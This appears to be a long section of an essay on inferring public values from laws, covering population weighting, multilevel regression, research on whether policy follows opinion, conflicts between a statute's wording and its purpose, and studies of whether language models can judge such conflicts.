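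Posner and Sunstein's conditions are a reasonable guide to which jurisdictions belong in a comparison. Jurisdictions whose people have no real vote usually fail the second condition. Observers should fix the list in advance, so that they can't include or exclude a country such as Sweden based on whether its laws support their view.

The choice of jurisdictions also depends on whose values are being inferred. An observer estimating Virginians' values can learn more from North Carolina than from Norway, even though North Carolina's legislators are more likely to have copied Virginia's laws. An observer looking for values that most of humanity shares needs to include places like Norway, and should choose countries with as little common history as possible.

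### Whether to weight by population

California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but each counts once in the Supreme Court's tally. In *Atkins*, Scalia calculated that the 18 states with exemptions held 44% of the population of all death penalty states. He considered weighting by population absurd, because he thought the Constitution required a consensus of sovereign states, not "a nose count of Americans". But population is the better weight for an observer who wants to know what most Americans value.

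Weighting jurisdictions by population can still mislead. If states with 60% of the population have a law that 51% of their residents support, and only 20% of people in the other states support it, then the law covers most of the country but has only about 39% support nationally. Population weights are also wrong for finding values that different cultures share, because India and China would dominate the result. Giving each independent legal tradition equal weight is better for that purpose.

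### Local values and errors

A jurisdiction whose law differs from all the others may have made a mistake, or its people may have different values. Statisticians often deal with this by partial pooling, which moves each local estimate towards the average of similar places. The weight on the local estimate is:

local weight = real variation ÷ (real variation + error variation)

Both kinds of variation are measured as variances, or squared standard deviations. Suppose one state's law implies 30% support for a policy, while similar states average 60%. If real opinion typically varies by 10 points between states and estimates from laws are typically off by 15, the local weight is 100 ÷ 325, or 0.31, and the pooled estimate is 51%. If real opinion varies by 20 points instead, the weight rises to 0.64 and the estimate falls to 41%. Pooling too heavily would hide the differences that an observer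 of a small community wants to find.

Local facts can help explain an unusual law. Most Indian states ban the slaughter of cows, but Nagaland and Mizoram do not. Most people in both states are Christian, so the difference almost certainly reflects local values. An observer can also check whether residents have had a recent chance to change the law, and whether the jurisdiction's other laws reflect the same values.

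Sometimes these checks wrongly discount a law that matches residents' preferences. New Jersey is the only US state that forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Its legislature passed the ban in 1949, by most accounts after service station owners complained about a cut-price self-service competitor. The law is old, probably captured and unique among the states, so an observer would probably dismiss it as an error. But in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents said they preferred to have someone else fill the tank.

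## Checking laws against opinion surveys

The New Jersey poll supported a petrol law that looked like a mistake, but a survey can also count against a law that looks sound. To check a provision against opinion, an observer takes three steps:

1. Find a survey question about what the provision actually does.
2. Estimate opinion for the target population, in the right place and at the right date.
3. Compare the two. If most people disagree with the law, look for the reason before lowering its weight.

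Finding a survey question that matches a law's content can be hard, because support can depend on how the question describes the law. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's *Collective Representation in Congress* used a large annual survey that described the 2017 US tax cuts without naming the act or the party behind it, and 58% of respondents were in favour. When Gallup asked in December 2017 about the tax changes that Republicans in Congress were considering, 29% approved. The neutral question matches the law's content better, because many of Gallup's respondents were probably judging the Republicans.

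Regular national polling began in the 1930s, so an observer can compare the Comstock Act of 1873 with what Americans think now but not with what they thought when it passed. The observer also needs to know how the pollster chose respondents. Rehnquist complained that this information was missing for the polls in *Atkins*.

### Local estimates from national polls

A national poll of 1,500 Americans will reach two or three people in Wyoming, far too few to represent the state. Multilevel regression with poststratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997, fills the gap with information about similar people elsewhere:

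1. Record each respondent's state, along with traits such as age, sex, race and education.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts support from the traits and the state. If a state has few respondents, the model pulls its estimate towards those of other states, which is the partial pooling described earlier.
3. Use the model to predict support among every type of person in every state, such as women over 65 with degrees in Wyoming, even if the poll reached none of them.
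4. Average the predictions for each state, weighting each type of person by how many of them the census counted there.

Suppose the model uses only education and predicts that 70% of graduates and 50% of other people support a ban. In a state where a quarter of adults are graduates, this implies 55% support. If people in that state are also 3 points less supportive than similar people elsewhere, the estimate falls to 52%.

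The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested the method in 2009 and found that one large national poll could produce accurate state estimates. Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tried it on a wider range of questions in 2013 and found that its accuracy varied a great deal. It does badly when opinion depends on something the model leaves out. For example, a national poll about petrol pumps would reach about 40 people in New Jersey, and their age and education would not explain why they like attendants. The model would therefore underestimate how much their views differ from other Americans'.

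### How often laws match opinion

Lax and Phillips applied the method to 39 policies in all 50 states in "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012). State policy matched majority opinion only 48% of the time, though more often on issues that got more public attention. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* confirms the deficit with newer data but reports some improvement on seven health and immigration policies. Matsusaka (2010) found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time on ten high-profile issues across the states.

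Laws can be evidence of public opinion even when policy matches opinion only 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, so the match rate is a poor measure of how much laws reveal. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are popular, and legislators adopt 32 of the popular ones and 4 of the 20 unpopular ones. Policy matches opinion in 48 cases, the 32 popular proposals that passed and the 16 unpopular ones that did not. Yet popular proposals were twice as likely to pass as unpopular ones, a likelihood ratio of 2, and 32 of the 36 new laws have majority support.

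We can calculate such a ratio from the work of Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, who compared public opinion with the outcome of 103 important proposals before Congress between 2006 and 2022. They found that Congress did what most people wanted on 55% of them. According to their figures, Congress passed about 54% of the popular proposals and about 40% of the unpopular ones. The ratio is only about 1.3, so learning that a proposal like these passed would raise the probability that most people supported it from 50% to about 57%.

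Among proposals that needed the approval of both chambers, the House passed 87% of the popular ones and 50% of the unpopular ones, while the Senate passed 54% and 35%. Failure in the House therefore cuts the odds that most people want a proposal by about three quarters, but failure in the Senate cuts them by less than a third. Forty-one senators can block most bills, and many popular bills never get a vote there. In their book *Representation in America*, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki conclude that Congress departs from majority rule mostly by letting popular bills stall, and less often by passing unpopular ones.

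These proposals were prominent and often divisive. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki suspect that Congress agrees with the public more often on routine business, which pollsters rarely ask about, so a ratio of 1.3 may be too low for ordinary laws.

European results are somewhat more encouraging. In 2019, Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov compared policy with opinion on specific issues in 31 European democracies and found a strong positive relationship. They found very little evidence that it depended on the electoral system or on how a country divided power. An observer comparing established democracies may therefore gain little by adjusting weights for these differences.

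### Whose opinion laws match

A law can match average opinion because legislators listened to average people, or because those people happened to agree with someone more influential. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to separate these explanations. For each of 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy, they recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They also estimated support among middle- and high-income people and measured which side powerful interest groups took.

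Gilens and Page compared the influence of affluent people, business groups and average citizens in one statistical model. They found that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none. A proposed policy change was adopted about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

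The two income groups usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to tell apart. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Bashir argued that the model tended to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens disputed Bashir's simulation in a published reply. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle agreed on more than 90% of issues, and that the rich got their way in 53% of the disagreements.

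Peter Enns has challenged the finding for a decade. His *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* showed that policy ended up roughly where the middle class would want it, even on issues where the middle class and the affluent disagreed. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that policy did not coincide with middle-class wishes often enough to keep middle-income Americans satisfied.

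Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes the original result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when someone combines the parts. Gilens had kept only the issues on which income groups differed. Some invented figures show how this could mislead:

| Issues | Support in the middle | Share of proposals adopted |
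|---|---|---|
| The affluent are keener | 40% | 40% |
| The affluent are keener | 60% | 60% |
| The affluent are less keen | 60% | 20% |
| The affluent are less keen | 80% | 40% |

For both kinds of issue, proposals are adopted more often when the middle class supports them more. If each row contains the same number of proposals, combining the two kinds of issue gives an adoption rate of 40% at every level of middle-class support, which would make it look as if that support had no effect.

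Much of this dispute is about whose views influence Congress, which matters less for inferring values from laws than for judging how democratic lawmaking is. Even if Congress listened only to the affluent, its laws would still be evidence of what the middle class wants on the many issues where the two groups agree. Where opinion divides by income, we can infer almost nothing from a law about which side the middle class took, so the law should get a weight close to 0 as evidence of majority preference.

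Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer reported in 2021 that German policy also follows the preferences of better-off citizens more closely, although private money plays a smaller part in German politics. Checking only lobbying and donation records would therefore miss some unequal influence.

The same kind of data can show how well laws reflect the values of a particular group. *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in U.S. Lawmaking* (Markarian, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) compares 134 federal decisions with the views of 520,000 people. White, Black, Latino and Asian American respondents each got what they wanted slightly less than half the time. But when Republicans controlled the government, Black respondents lost 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white respondents. White respondents did equally well under either party. Someone estimating Black Americans' values should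 therefore give somewhat less weight to laws from years of Republican control.

### Criminal codes and ordinary judgments of blame

In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Robinson and Darley compared American criminal codes with public opinion in more detail than any poll. In 18 studies, they gave people short descriptions of crimes and asked how much punishment, if any, the offender deserved.

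The respondents supported many basic principles of the codes. They punished deliberate harm more than careless harm, and excused some people with severe mental illness. But many codes allow a conviction for attempt once someone takes a substantial step towards a crime, and 77% of respondents would not have punished the person at that point. About 80% would have held a person liable for failing to rescue a stranger when it was safe to do so, though American law generally does not require such a rescue.

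In some of the rescue cases, respondents often chose to convict the person but impose no punishment. A yes-or-no question about whether the conduct should be a crime would have missed this difference between condemning and punishing, which also matters for Alabama's adultery law.

Respondents also accepted more violence against thieves and attackers than the codes allow. Robinson and Darley suggest that people may have thought the police and courts were failing to deal with criminals. They ran the studies around 1990, when American crime rates were near their peak. If this explanation is right, the gap partly reflected low confidence in the police and courts, and a new survey might find a smaller one.

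*Undemocratic Crimes* includes "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders, among the common rules that conflict with the community's sense of justice. Yet 72% of California voters approved such a law in 1994. In 2012, after seeing people get life sentences for minor thefts, 69% voted to narrow it. People can like a rule in general and dislike its results in particular cases, so an observer should ask about both.

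A survey in one place may also be a poor guide to opinion in another. Robinson and Kurzban report in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* that people in different cultures largely agree about violence, theft and fraud. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that judgments of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups. Until somebody settles this, it is safer to survey each target population separately, even about theft.

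### Nay's case against polls

Nay ranks polls below legislation partly because legislators risk their jobs if they misread the public. Nay also argues that polls are not available at the local level, cover only mainstream issues, and produce results that depend heavily on wording and sampling.

Multilevel regression weakens the point about local opinion, but the point still has some force. The tax questions show that the point about wording is sound, and polls can be wrong for other reasons too. Shortly before Switzerland voted in 2009 on whether to ban new minarets, a major poll put support for the ban at 37%, but 57.5% of voters approved it. Nay is also right about coverage, since Congress passed nearly 3,000 laws in roughly the period from which Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki drew their 103 proposals.

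The claim about legislators' jobs has the least support. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) studied 33 state laws that opponents had forced to a referendum, comparing 4,192 votes by legislators with how each legislator's own district later voted on the same law. This avoids the wording problem because the public and the legislators answered the same question.

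Legislators matched their districts' wishes 66% of the time. Matsusaka found no reliable difference between legislators in closely fought seats and those in safe ones, or between those who could run again and those who couldn't. If fear of losing office kept legislators in line, the first group in each pair should have matched more often. When legislators' ideology conflicted with their constituents' wishes, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. The 66% figure probably understates how often legislators match their districts on laws in general, since people rarely force a referendum on a law that everyone likes.

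Matsusaka's explanation is that voters tend to choose legislators who already agree with them. If so, law can be evidence of public opinion even if legislators never read a poll. Law probably matches opinion more closely on subjects that people had in mind when they voted than on those no candidate mentioned, so an observer should trust laws on those subjects more.

Legislators who do try to follow opinion may misjudge it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies, so the errors were systematic.

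When a good survey covers a subject, it should usually count for more than the law. If a carefully worded poll identifies the majority side 90% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 9, compared with about 1.3 for the passage of a prominent bill in Congress.

### Using surveys to set the weights

Even if surveys are better evidence of people's values, law is still useful because pollsters have never asked about most of it. A state code has thousands of sections, and few people would answer questions about all of them. But surveys can show how closely certain kinds of law follow opinion, and an observer can use that to decide how much weight to give similar laws that no survey covers.

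For example, a researcher collects 200 past proposals, including ones that failed, and matches each to a good survey question. Half of them would have given a large benefit to a small organised group. These figures are invented:

| Type of proposal | Passed if most people were in favour | Passed if most people were opposed | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No small group gains | 45 of 60 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2.5 | 1 |
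| A small group gains | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The researcher sets the first type's weight at 1 as a baseline. The second type's weight is 0.2 because 2.5 to the power of 0.2 is 1.2. Suppose the code also requires florists to have a licence, and nobody has polled the public about it. The rule benefits existing florists, so it gets a weight of 0.2 and raises the probability of majority support from 50% to 55% instead of 71%.

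Even with 200 proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.2 runs from about 0.84 to 1.7, so the right weight could be anything from 0 to about 0.6. Halving this uncertainty would take about four times as many proposals, and dividing them further by age or subject would take even more.

The surveyed laws may also match opinion more or less often than the rest. Lax and Phillips's results suggest that obscure policies match opinion less often than famous ones, whereas Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki expect routine business to match more often. A researcher could test this by drawing provisions at random and surveying the public about them.

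A survey used to check a law must make it easy for people to say they have no opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it.

### When a gap should not count against a law

A law that protects a minority may express a value that the survey question leaves out. James Prothro and Charles Grigg found in 1960 that nearly everyone they interviewed in two American cities endorsed majority rule and minority rights in the abstract, but many rejected particular applications, such as letting a communist give a speech. The Swiss vote on minarets is good evidence of what most voters wanted done about minarets, but it does not show that the Swiss put no value on religious freedom. The observer should therefore lower the weight of the old rule only as evidence of what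 people want done about minarets. To learn about the wider principle, the observer should ask about other religions and other freedoms, and should also ask the people the law protects.

On technical subjects, the gap between the law and survey answers may be mostly noise. In 2001 the US government cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Few people have a view on the right number, and their answers would depend on how the pollster explained it. People do have views on how much they would pay for safer water and whether scientists should set the limit. But an observer should not call a subject technical merely because lawyers find it difficult. The law of criminal attempts fills textbooks, yet Robinson and Darley's respondents had no trouble judging a man caught halfway through a theft.

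Laws also change the opinions that surveys record. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, because people who get the extra spending they wanted stop asking for more. Suppose most people want a state to spend $60 million a year on parks and it spends $40 million. Legislators raise the budget to $60 million, and a poll then finds that most people oppose spending more. Nobody has changed their mind about parks, but the result looks like a backlash. The observer should instead ask how much people want the state to spend on parks in total.

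Opinion can also move towards a law, as American opinion on interracial marriage did long after the courts had acted. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, and Geoffrey Fong and colleagues found that support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% of Irish smokers before the law to 46% afterwards. A survey from 2003 would have been strong evidence that the law did not reflect what smokers wanted at the time, but a poor guide to what they thought two years later.

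New Jersey's drivers may like gas station attendants partly because the law has kept most of them from getting used to pumping their own gas. This doesn't matter to an observer who wants to know what residents prefer now, but the poll is almost no evidence that residents in 1949 wanted the ban.

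## When a law's wording conflicts with its purpose

Most statutes have no opinion poll to check them against, but an observer can still compare a statute's wording with its purpose. A letter-purpose conflict occurs when a law's wording requires a result contrary to its purpose. The conflict may mean that someone distorted the law or that the law is out of date. But it may also just be the result of a badly written sentence, so the observer has to find the cause before changing the law's weight.

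### Vehicles in the park

Hart, the British philosopher who answered Radbruch, gave the standard example in 1958, a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. People might argue about whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, but it plainly covers an ordinary car, and nobody needs moral reasoning to see this. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with a harder case, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but if the rule's purpose is to keep visitors safe, there is no reason to exclude a truck that never moves.

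Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, explain why conflicts between a law's wording and its purpose are normal. Legislators forbid a type of action because it often leads to harm, but the ban never matches the harm exactly. A drink-driving law, for example, catches some drivers who endanger no one and misses others who are dangerous when sober. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart's two reasons why rules fit future cases badly, and thinks they also apply to rules for AI systems. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case ("relative ignorance of fact"), and they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee ("relative indeterminacy of aim"). A single odd result is therefore very weak evidence that anyone distorted the law.

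Fuller thought that finding a rule's purpose meant judging morally what aim it should serve. An observer estimating values can't use purpose in this sense, because the answer would reflect the observer's own values. The observer needs the historical purpose, which is what the people who made the law were trying to achieve.

### The rector of Holy Trinity

In 1885 the US Congress made it illegal to help a foreigner immigrate under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Two years later the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued the church for the penalty.

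In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), Justice David Brewer conceded that the church's contract with a foreign clergyman was "within the letter" of the act. The act's listed exceptions included actors, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergy. The Court still ruled for the church, because Brewer concluded that Congress had wanted only to stop employers from importing cheap unskilled labour. The act's title mentioned only "labor", and the petitions and testimony that reached Congress had complained about employers who shipped in large numbers of workers at low wages, not about a surplus of foreign clergymen.

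Brewer's best evidence was a Senate committee report. The committee would have preferred the words "manual labor" and "manual service", but it recommended the bill unchanged because it expected courts to read the bill as if it used those words and wanted it to pass before the session ended. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule pointed out in 1998 that the bill did not pass until the next session, when senators had time to change the phrase but didn't. But Congress added ministers to the exceptions in 1891, which suggests that their omission had been an oversight. Brewer also argued that Americans were "a religious people", quoting documents as old as Columbus's commission, but these are very weak evidence of what Congress was trying to do in 1885.

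The act is therefore decent evidence that many Americans objected to imported cheap labour, but almost none that they objected to foreign clergy. The House committee's report shows concern for wages, but also a contempt for poor immigrants that is not apparent in the act's wording. It describes the workers as mostly from "the lowest social stratum".

In extreme cases courts rely on the absurdity doctrine. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) defines it as allowing a court to disregard or modify a provision if applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. Brewer's examples include a Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon who bled a man who had collapsed in a fit. An English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison did not apply to prisoners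 who escaped when the prison was on fire. A Kentucky sheriff who arrested a mail carrier for murder was not guilty of obstructing the mail. Absurd results in cases like these are no reason to discount a law. The Bologna law is still good evidence that people there wanted less bloodshed in the streets.

### Using a conflict as a flag

An observer can search for conflicts in four steps:

1. State the law's purpose from evidence other than the disputed words, such as committee reports, debates and the events that led to the law. Do this before looking at any results.
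2. List cases that the wording covers, and cases that it leaves out although the purpose would include them.
3. Mark the results that the purpose opposes, and estimate how common they are.
4. Find out what caused the mismatch.

A 1956 Irish act requires applicants for citizenship to have had a year's "continuous residence" in the country immediately before they apply. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, describes how Roderick Jones, an Australian, lost in the High Court in 2019 because the judge took "continuous" to mean unbroken. On that reading, a day trip abroad would disqualify anyone. Suppose the debates from 1956 show that legislators wanted new citizens to have settled in Ireland. The High Court's reading would then conflict with the law's purpose, and would do so often, since most people travel at some point in a year. But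 no organised group gained from the conflict, so the most likely cause is loose drafting. The Court of Appeal called the High Court's reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. The observer can give the law the same weight as before.

### What caused the mismatch

Careless drafting is the most innocent reason a law's wording conflicts with its purpose. In 2007 Arkansas legislators tried to set the minimum age for marriage at 18, with an exception for pregnant teenagers. A stray "not" in the law let children of any age marry with their parents' consent, as long as they were not pregnant. Legislators corrected the error the following year. An observer should ignore the mistaken words and still give the law full weight as evidence for its purpose.

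Sometimes a law's wording fits its purpose until conditions change. A 1986 US law on the privacy of electronic messages let the government obtain emails without a warrant once they had been on a company's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then and people downloaded the messages they wanted to keep, so an old email on a server looked abandoned. People now leave years of private correspondence there. The 180-day rule is reasonable evidence of what Americans thought in 1986, but it needs a large discount for obsolescence as evidence of what Americans think today.

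A mismatch can also be a deliberate compromise. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination by most landlords but exempted many who lived in a building with no more than four homes. The exemption conflicts with the law's purpose, but it is evidence of how far support for the ban went, so the observer should not discount it for the mismatch. Struchiner and colleagues note that legislators who disagree about outcomes can often still agree on a text. Vague wording helps, as He and colleagues point out, because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Such a law may have no single purpose, as Linde said of many bills, and the observer should then record each side's purpose separately.

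The remaining cause is a loophole that someone obtained. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, from the Safe Drinking Water Act's rules on underground injection. Critics named the exemption after Halliburton, an energy company that helped pioneer fracking and stood to gain from the change. Defenders answered that states already regulated fracking and that a federal study had found little risk to drinking water. The observer should apply the capture tests to the exemption, not the whole act.

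Compromises and loopholes can look identical in a statute, but the legislative record helps to tell them apart. An exemption was probably a compromise if the law's supporters openly accepted it in return for votes, and probably a loophole if it appeared late in a long bill, helped a few firms and had no one defending it in public.

### The textualist reply

Textualists think courts should apply a statute's wording even if the result seems to defeat its purpose. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, recounts that Justice Scalia sharply criticised the *Holy Trinity* decision for putting "unexpressed legislative intent" above the text. The wording is the only thing that both houses vote on and the president signs. A judge who searches enough speeches can find support for almost any purpose. If a statute is a deal, as Easterbrook thought many were, a result that seems to defeat its purpose may be what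 one side bargained for.

This is a strong reason to state the purpose before looking at results, and to be careful with committee reports, since staff or lobbyists may write passages hoping a court will quote them. But an observer, unlike a judge, doesn't have to choose a single reading and can weight the wording and the purpose separately, as in the copyright example.

Clear conflicts between wording and purpose may be less common in court than the famous examples suggest. *Standard Textualism* reviews every divided US Supreme Court decision on a statute's meaning from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 terms, and finds that the disputes were rarely between a text-based reading and a purpose-based one in the way scholars would expect. But these are a few dozen disputes among judges who mostly accept textualist methods, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary statutes produce results that lawmakers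 did not want.

A law can be unsound even when its wording matches its purpose, because interest groups that shape a law from the start can choose both. The official purpose of US sugar quotas is to support American growers, and the quotas do support them, so comparing wording with purpose reveals no conflict. The comparison works better on the Filled Milk Act. Its supporters claimed to be protecting shoppers from fraud, but the act banned even honestly labelled tins. The observer should therefore compare the wording with the purpose that supporters gave in public, even if they probably had a different one.

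Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the laws on some subject are captured, and that wording conflicts with purpose in 50% of captured laws and 30% of the others. Finding a conflict then raises the probability that a law is captured from 20% to 29%, and finding none lowers it to 15%. A conflict is a reason to investigate, but the discount should depend on the results of the investigation.

### How people weigh letter and purpose

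Struchiner and colleagues tested the disagreement between Hart and Fuller on ordinary people. In their first study, 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had run around, jumped and barked. Each volunteer judged four cases from a set that included a stuffed dog, a quiet, toy-like dog in a handbag, and a dog in a very realistic pig costume. Across this and three more studies, a rule's wording and purpose both influenced whether people thought someone had broken it, but wording had more influence.

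*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) found the same preference for wording over purpose in a survey experiment across 15 countries, part of a set of studies with 5,794 participants. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver with a trace of alcohol on the breath. A driver who had used mouthwash violated the law's wording but not its purpose, while one who had taken ecstasy did the reverse. The preference for wording varied in strength between countries because people's moral views of the act influenced their answers to different degrees. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. Participants also became more literal in a game that rewarded two players for giving the same answer without communicating, probably because wording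 is easier to agree on.

These results support giving the wording its own weight, since people seem to rely mostly on wording to decide what a rule requires. But the participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, not whether the conduct should be illegal. A person can think the mouthwash driver broke the law and also that the law should have an exception.

The experiments by Flanagan and colleagues raise a problem for anyone looking for conflicts. In one, 127 students at an Irish university read about rules that had either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a king set a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. When a driver defeated a good purpose, students' agreement that the driver had broken the rule rose by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. Defeating a bad purpose raised it by only 0.35, a difference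 that could easily be due to chance.

People therefore seem to count a rule's purpose mainly when they approve of it. In another of the experiments, changing the character of the person in the story also affected whether people thought someone who had broken only the wording had broken the rule. An observer who relies on intuition to find conflicts between wording and purpose will tend to find them where they dislike the result, and may end up discounting laws they disagree with. To reduce this risk, one person can write down the purpose from the historical record, and another can judge the cases without knowing how the answers will affect the weight given to the law. Allowing time also helps, because people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on purpose and less on wording than people who had to wait.

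*Purposes in law and in life* (Almeida, Knobe and colleagues) reports from four studies that people attribute purposes to rules by the same criteria they use for physical objects. People may therefore be able to state a law's purpose without legal training, though they do need access to the record.

### Whether AI systems can find conflicts

A language model could list and judge cases for thousands of provisions if it applies rules roughly as people do. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compared four models with 115 people on cases much like those of the dogs in the restaurant. The researchers wrote some of the cases after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Wording and purpose both affected every model's judgments, and both people and models gave wording less weight in the new cases.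 When the researchers repeated the experiment with newer, cheaper models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.775.

In the first comparison, the models' ratings of the same case varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points compared with about 1.2. Asking one model the same question many times would therefore hide much of the disagreement in a real population. A model that follows human judgments this closely may also share people's tendency to recognise only purposes they approve of, but these experiments did not test that.

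Models also disagree with each other. He and colleagues asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two of those, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. The models usually preferred broad readings, which are closer to purpose than to literal wording, but this varied by rule.

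The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, using 12 methods based on legal practice. Naming a method usually reduced disagreement, although some methods worked for one rule and not another. An observer should therefore choose the method in advance and send provisions the models disagree on to a human reviewer. Statutes are usually more precise than these rules, so models may agree on them more often. But agreement does not prove accuracy, because five models told to read a law narrowly could all miss its purpose.

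How much text a model is given also affects its judgments. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tests models on 57 rules that OpenAI wrote for its own systems. The models were less likely to judge that a rule had been broken when given the whole set than when given that rule alone. Likewise, a model given one section of a statute may report more conflicts than one given the whole act. It is better to provide the whole act, since the exceptions may be in another section.

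In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) provide some evidence on whether models notice that a rule is defective. They gave models messages from invented users who wanted to get around a rule. The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of cases where it was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or where the user had a good reason for an exception, and in 4.5% of cases where the rule was sound.

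Suppose these rates applied to a code of 1,000 provisions, 50 of them defective. The models would flag about 29 of the defective provisions and miss the other 21. They would also flag about 43 sound provisions, so only 40% of the flags would be correct.

Models could do better or worse than this in practice. Nobody asked them to assess the rules, and they would probably notice more defects if asked directly. But a model can discuss a defect and still misjudge it, and the AI grader counted more responses as discussing the defect than human reviewers did. The messages also included the facts that made each rule defective, which someone checking a statute would first have to find, and Pattison and colleagues kept only obvious injustices. A model that saw only the text could not tell a compromise from a loophole, because the difference depends on who asked for the wording and what they gave in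 return.

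## Combining the tests into one weight

The tests can give different results for the same law. A rule that florists need a licence may be recent, valid and well enforced, but still exist because established florists wanted fewer competitors. To use the rule as evidence, an observer has to combine these results into one discount weight. The observer can use gates, which exclude some evidence outright, scores, which add or multiply the test results, or fitted models, which estimate the weights from laws on which surveys show what people think.

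### Gates

A test can serve as a gate only if it has a yes-or-no answer that settles whether the evidence counts. An observer can exclude the stray "not" that briefly let young children marry in Arkansas, because no legislator meant it. If a court rules a law void, the law's survival after that date counts for nothing, but the original vote still counts.

Gates work badly for matters of degree, such as lobbying. A gate against lobbied laws would exclude federal meat inspection, which the American public wanted. Because businesses lobby on most laws that affect them, it would also leave the observer mainly with criminal and family law, and the observer might conclude that Americans care little about clean water or safe workplaces.

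Some medical researchers still prefer pass/fail gates. *Evidence Synthesis in Harm Assessment of Medicines Using the Example of Rosiglitazone*, a paper on a diabetes drug and heart attacks, notes that many experts think using quality scores as weights can bias the result. It proposes admitting only studies that score at least 0.7. But this cut-off still requires a score, and if applied to laws, it would exclude one that scored 0.69 and admit one that scored 0.71.

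### Scores

A score needs a number for each test and a rule for combining the numbers. Suppose 1 means no reason to discount, and the florist rule gets 0.7 for democratic pedigree, 0.2 for capture, 0.7 for age and 1 for enforcement. The average is 0.65 and the product is about 0.10.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Averaging is wrong for the florist rule, because diligent inspectors are not evidence that the public wanted it. Multiplying largely avoids this problem, but the weight then falls with every test the observer adds, even if the law does well on all of them. For example, ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

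The observer must also decide how much each test counts. In *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) used five ways of weighting a 14-item quality checklist to score the same 28 studies of ultrasound as a test for a urinary condition in children. The best and worst studies were mostly the same under all five schemes, but the rankings in the middle differed. For one type of ultrasound, better studies appeared to find the test more accurate under four schemes and less accurate under the fifth. Most of these differences could have been chance, but a reviewer using only one scheme would not have seen them.

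Whiting and colleagues recommend examining each item separately and dropping the overall score. An observer inferring values from laws still has to combine the scores into one weight to apply Bayes' rule, but can publish the separate scores beside it.

### Fitted models

A researcher can instead estimate the weights from data, by extending the earlier comparison of past proposals with surveys to several circumstances at once. A statistical model estimates how much public support raised a proposal's chance of passing, and how much lobbying, a hurried debate or other circumstances weakened that link. Because the model includes these circumstances together, it can avoid counting overlapping ones twice.

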